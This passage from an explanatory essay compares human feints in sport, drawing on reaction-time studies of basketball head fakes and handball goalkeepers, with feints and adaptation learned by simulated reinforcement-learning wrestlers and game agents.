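The force plate shows that the students lost some of this time correcting a shift of weight in the wrong direction. To move left, a person first shifts weight onto the right foot to push off. When the passer's head and the ball went the same way, the students began this shift after 212 ms. After a head fake they began at about the same time, 218 ms, but shifted onto the wrong foot. The error peaked at about 11 millimetres, after 312 ms. They then reversed it and pushed off properly, and nobody pressed the wrong button.

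The students also did a version of the task in which they only said "left" or "right". The head fake still delayed their answers by 64 ms, but their weight no longer shifted the wrong way first. So the false start seems to happen only when someone is preparing to move.

The timing of the head turn matters too. Polzien, Güldenpenning and Weigelt (2021), in *A question of (perfect) timing*, showed still pictures to 23 people without basketball expertise and varied how long before the pass the head turned. The table gives some of the average reaction times.

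| Head turns before the pass by | Honest pass | Fake pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 422 ms | 424 ms | 2 ms |
| 200 ms | 354 ms | 382 ms | 27 ms |
| 300 ms | 347 ms | 381 ms | 34 ms |
| 600 ms | 347 ms | 370 ms | 23 ms |
| 800 ms | 348 ms | 364 ms | 16 ms |

The gap between reactions to fake and honest passes was largest when the head turned 300 ms before the ball moved. The early turn sped up both reactions, perhaps because it warned that a pass was coming, but it helped more with honest passes. Reactions to fakes were slowest when the head and ball moved together, so a passer who cares only about the fake pass might do better without the 300 ms lead, although defenders in a real game have other warnings of a pass. Still pictures also seem to understate the effect of a head fake. In an earlier comparison, the fake slowed viewers' reactions by 6 ms with stills and 56 ms with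 video.

### A second signal too soon

A feint and the real action that follows give an opponent two signals in quick succession. People respond more slowly to the second signal if they are still processing the first, a delay called the psychological refractory period. The delay gets longer as the gap between the signals gets shorter. *The Effect of Brain Anodal and Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* links this delay to feints in sport and discusses one explanation, a bottleneck in which people can select only one response at a time, so the second has to wait.

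*Domain-Specific and Unspecific Reaction Times in Experienced Team Handball Goalkeepers and Novices* (Helm, Reiser and Munzert, 2016) describes a test that simulates a goalkeeper falling for a fake. Fifteen experienced goalkeepers and 15 novices stood in a handball goal and moved a hand to the upper left or right corner when a picture of a ball appeared on that side of a screen. In some trials, the ball vanished and another appeared on the other side 156 ms after the first, so they had to break off the first movement and go to the other corner.

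The goalkeepers reacted to a single ball in 218 ms and to the second of two in 263 ms. Novices took 259 and 303 ms. Both groups were therefore about 44 ms slower to react to the second ball, and years of facing fakes had not shortened this delay for the goalkeepers. Helm and colleagues suggest that in a real match goalkeepers may have time to react to the fake, return to their starting position and then react to the throw.

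If the goalkeepers had to finish one reaction before starting the next, their second reaction would have been delayed by at least 62 ms (218 − 156). The actual delay was shorter, which suggests that only part of a reaction has to wait. The first reaction also slowed, to 266 ms, in trials where a second ball appeared.

In the earlier sumo example, an extra 44 ms would lengthen the 0.15-second window for the sidestep by almost a third. A simulated wrestler normally has no such bottleneck. Its network computes a new action from the latest observation at every step and takes no longer when two surprises come close together. But its memory may still carry a wrong expectation from one step to the next, and its body still has momentum.

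### How people and agents learn to feint

Mordatch, the lead researcher on OpenAI's wrestlers, told Quartz that the agent seemed to be "matching what humans might be doing in a similar wrestling setting". The wrestlers lowered their heads and torsos and held their arms out to the side, much as human sumo wrestlers do. People and agents with similar bodies, under similar physics, will tend to develop similar stances and perhaps similar tricks, though they can arrive at them in very different ways.

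People can learn the basic form of a feint from a demonstration. In *Practice reduces the costs of producing head fakes in basketball*, Böer, Weigelt and colleagues (2023) showed 24 novices four short videos of passes with and without head fakes and gave them instructions. The novices then made 32 practice passes, with feedback after each one, before making 320 passes a day for five days. They decided whether to fake by the colour of a pictured defender's shirt.

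On the first day, the novices took longer to start a fake pass than an honest one if they had 400 ms or less to prepare. After one day of practice, the extra delay disappeared when they had 400 ms to prepare and shrank when they had no time to prepare. Hesitation can give a fake away. Böer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with real and fake throws, in which a delay of 100 ms before the throw raised the chance that the defender would judge it a fake by more than 10%.

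Simulated wrestlers need far more practice. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017), the companion paper to the original sumo study, used opponents that had already completed 700 rounds of self-play, with 90 bouts in each round. That is 63,000 bouts, compared with 1600 passes in the whole basketball course.

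The comparison favors people, though, because the novices could already stand, throw and turn their heads, and they knew from everyday life that people usually look where they are about to act. A simulated wrestler has to learn balance and tactics together. Böer and colleagues also measured how quickly people could produce a head fake but did not test whether it would fool anyone. Learning to feint convincingly may take much longer, and *The Perception of Deceptive Information Can Be Enhanced by Training* notes that athletes may spend considerable time learning deceptive actions. An agent that uses Liu and Peng's templates is closer to the human novice, because a designer has already supplied the movement.

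Human athletes also learn by trial and reward. Raffan and colleagues recount how the tennis player Pete Sampras developed a notoriously hard-to-read serve. His junior coach reportedly called out the direction only late in the serving motion. A motion that committed Sampras to one side too early would have failed whenever the coach called the other, so the drill rewarded him for keeping both options open. The result was a disguise, which hides the real action without suggesting a false one. Athletes could acquire a feint in the same way. A player who stumbles, sees a defender fall for it and tries the movement again is learning much as an AI trained with a policy gradient does. None of these studies measured how many of an athlete's feints begin like this and how many are taught or copied from others.

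### Habits and cues

A head fake works on people who have never played basketball because it exploits a habit from outside the game. In one experiment in the 2017 review, 24 novices responded to blocks of passes. The head fake slowed them when 25% or 50% of the passes in a block were fakes, but not when 75% were.

In the block where the head pointed away from the pass 75% of the time, someone who learned only from these pictures should have reacted faster to fakes than to honest passes. Instead, the delay in reacting to fakes disappeared without reversing. This may be because recent experience was competing with a much older tendency to follow the direction of another person's head.

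An agent trained from scratch has no such older tendency. If it could observe the passer's head and had met only passers who faked 75% of the time, it would have learned from the reward to go the opposite way. Its weaknesses come from regularities in its training. An agent that has learned to charge at the edge of the ring can fall for a sidestep, and the Dota 2 bot that attacked whenever it expected to win could fall for a human's early healing items. Experienced boxers' responses to feints suggest that human defenders also have weaknesses of this kind.

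People also have to choose where to look, and an opponent can exploit that. Raffan and colleagues describe a test in which footballers tried to intercept a pass from a kicker who looked the wrong way half the time. The kicker's gaze therefore gave no useful information, but both skilled and less skilled players did worse when it was misleading. Knowing where to look may not be enough to prevent this. In another study, expert coaches told basketball defenders to watch the opponent's torso, but fakes still drew their attention to the head or the ball.

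A simulated wrestler doesn't have to direct its eyes, because its network receives every observation at every step. In Al-Shedivat and colleagues' sumo game, RoboSumo, these include the positions of both wrestlers, the agent's own joint angles, the corresponding velocities and the forces on its body. The paper doesn't list the opponent's joint angles. If agents don't receive them, an opponent's raised leg could mislead an agent only by shifting the opponent's position or touching the agent, and a lean of the whole body would be a more promising feint. In the original sumo game, agents observed the opponent's joint angles, so they could in principle learn to respond to a fake made with a single limb.

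Expert rugby players learn to follow an opponent's centre of mass. An agent that receives its opponent's exact position may have similar evidence from the start, but it can still give that evidence too little weight. A feint that fools people with a glance has no effect on a network that receives no information about eyes.

### Adjusting to an opponent

People can adjust to fakes very quickly. In one experiment, basketball experts, footballers and non-athletes reacted to pictures of passes. The head fake slowed all three groups by similar amounts overall, but it did not slow the basketball experts when the previous trial was also a fake. The footballers and non-athletes did not adjust in this way. In the experiment that varied the share of fakes, however, novices did respond to the preceding pass. Some of these adjustments from one picture to the next may be automatic. Over a match, experienced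 players can also learn an opponent's preferences, such as a favourite move at a particular score.

Most of the agents described so far have fixed parameters during a match. They can respond to what has just happened, especially if their networks have memory, but they don't learn new responses. AlphaStar, for example, brought its army home every time MaNa raided its base.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues tried to train agents that could keep learning while they played. Their method is a form of meta-learning, which means training a system so that it can later learn quickly. The agent starts with parameters θ (theta) and, after some bouts, computes new ones:

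φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

L is the loss (here the negative of the reward in recent bouts), ∇L is its gradient, and α sets the step size. Ordinary training aims for a θ that plays well as it stands, while meta-learning aims for values of θ and α that give good play in the next round, after the update, when the opponent may have changed. The researchers used three such updates in a row, each with its own step size.

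The researchers tested the meta-learning method on three types of multi-legged wrestler, called Ant, Bug and Spider, in long matches against opponents that the agents hadn't met in training. After every three bouts, they replaced the opponent with a slightly more experienced version of itself, which had 90 more bouts of self-play, as if it were learning too. The meta-learning agents usually raised their win rates within about 100 bouts, while the win rates of agents that used other methods often fell.

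When rounds had more than 50 bouts, agents that just continued ordinary PPO training during the match also learned to compete with the improving opponents. The meta-learning agents did about as well with 90 bouts a round as with three, probably because they always made only three updates from the same starting point.

These agents also had much more guidance than a reward for winning, because during the test matches they continued to earn rewards for staying near the centre of the ring, moving towards the opponent and pushing it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues say their method is unlikely to work when rewards are rare. This matters for feints because the original wrestler developed its sidestep when it was rewarded only for the result of the bout. The researchers counted wins but not tricks, so it is unknown whether any agent learned within a match to stop falling for a trick.

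Later intention modelling by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gives an agent a representation of what its opponent is trying to do. This could let the agent change its play during a match without changing its parameters. But to resist a feint, the agent has to learn when the signs of an attack are unreliable, as well as recognise when an opponent intends to attack.

### New opponents and new games

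A head fake transfers easily to new opponents because most people share the habit it exploits. Defensive skill seems to transfer less well. The footballers in the picture experiment didn't adjust to fakes the way the basketball experts did, although football has plenty of fakes too. Helm's goalkeepers were about 40 ms faster than novices when they had to make a handball save, but their advantage was smaller and not statistically significant when they only had to lift a finger from a button.

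Learned behaviour can be even more closely tied to its training. OpenAI's simulated athletes at first failed against unfamiliar opponents, and agents retrained against the strange opponents that had beaten them learned to beat those opponents but not new ones. The RoboSumo agents did better against unfamiliar wrestlers, but those wrestlers had the same three body types and had learned by a similar method. A harder test would be to take an agent with a known feint and match it against people, scripted players and networks trained in other ways. If the feint misled all of them, it would be exploiting something more general than one training partner's habits.

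No one has published a test of whether an agent that has learned to feint in wrestling would learn to feint faster in another sport, such as football. People can at least apply the idea of a feint to something new. A coach can tell a basketball player who already feints with the head to feint with the hips, and the player can try it at once.

### Knowing that one is feinting

Raffan and colleagues count a movement as deceptive only if the athlete intends to mislead. By their definition, a penalty taker who loses balance and sends the goalkeeper the wrong way has made an honest mistake, as has the invented wrestler whose first sidestep was a stumble. They find cases like Sampras's serve harder, because his coach meant to make it unreadable, but Sampras himself presumably didn't intend to hide anything each time he served. They conclude that such a serve isn't deceptive, but acknowledge that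 this is awkward.

Many well-practised human feints may resemble learned ones. Böer and colleagues suggest that with enough practice, a cue can come to trigger a head fake directly, without the athlete choosing anew between possible movements. A boxer who sees a raised guard and feints before thinking would then be acting much like a learned policy, which turns an observation into an action.

An athlete can explain a feint to a teammate or agree to spar without it, but OpenAI's wrestler can do neither with its sidestep. Novices in the basketball experiment faked or passed honestly depending on the shirt's colour, because the researchers had asked them to. The wrestler's network has no input for such a request, and its outputs only control its joints. To make it fight without the sidestep, someone would have to retrain it or alter the network. These limits would hold even if the network represented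 what its opponent expected, so its inability to explain the sidestep is not evidence that it lacks such a representation.
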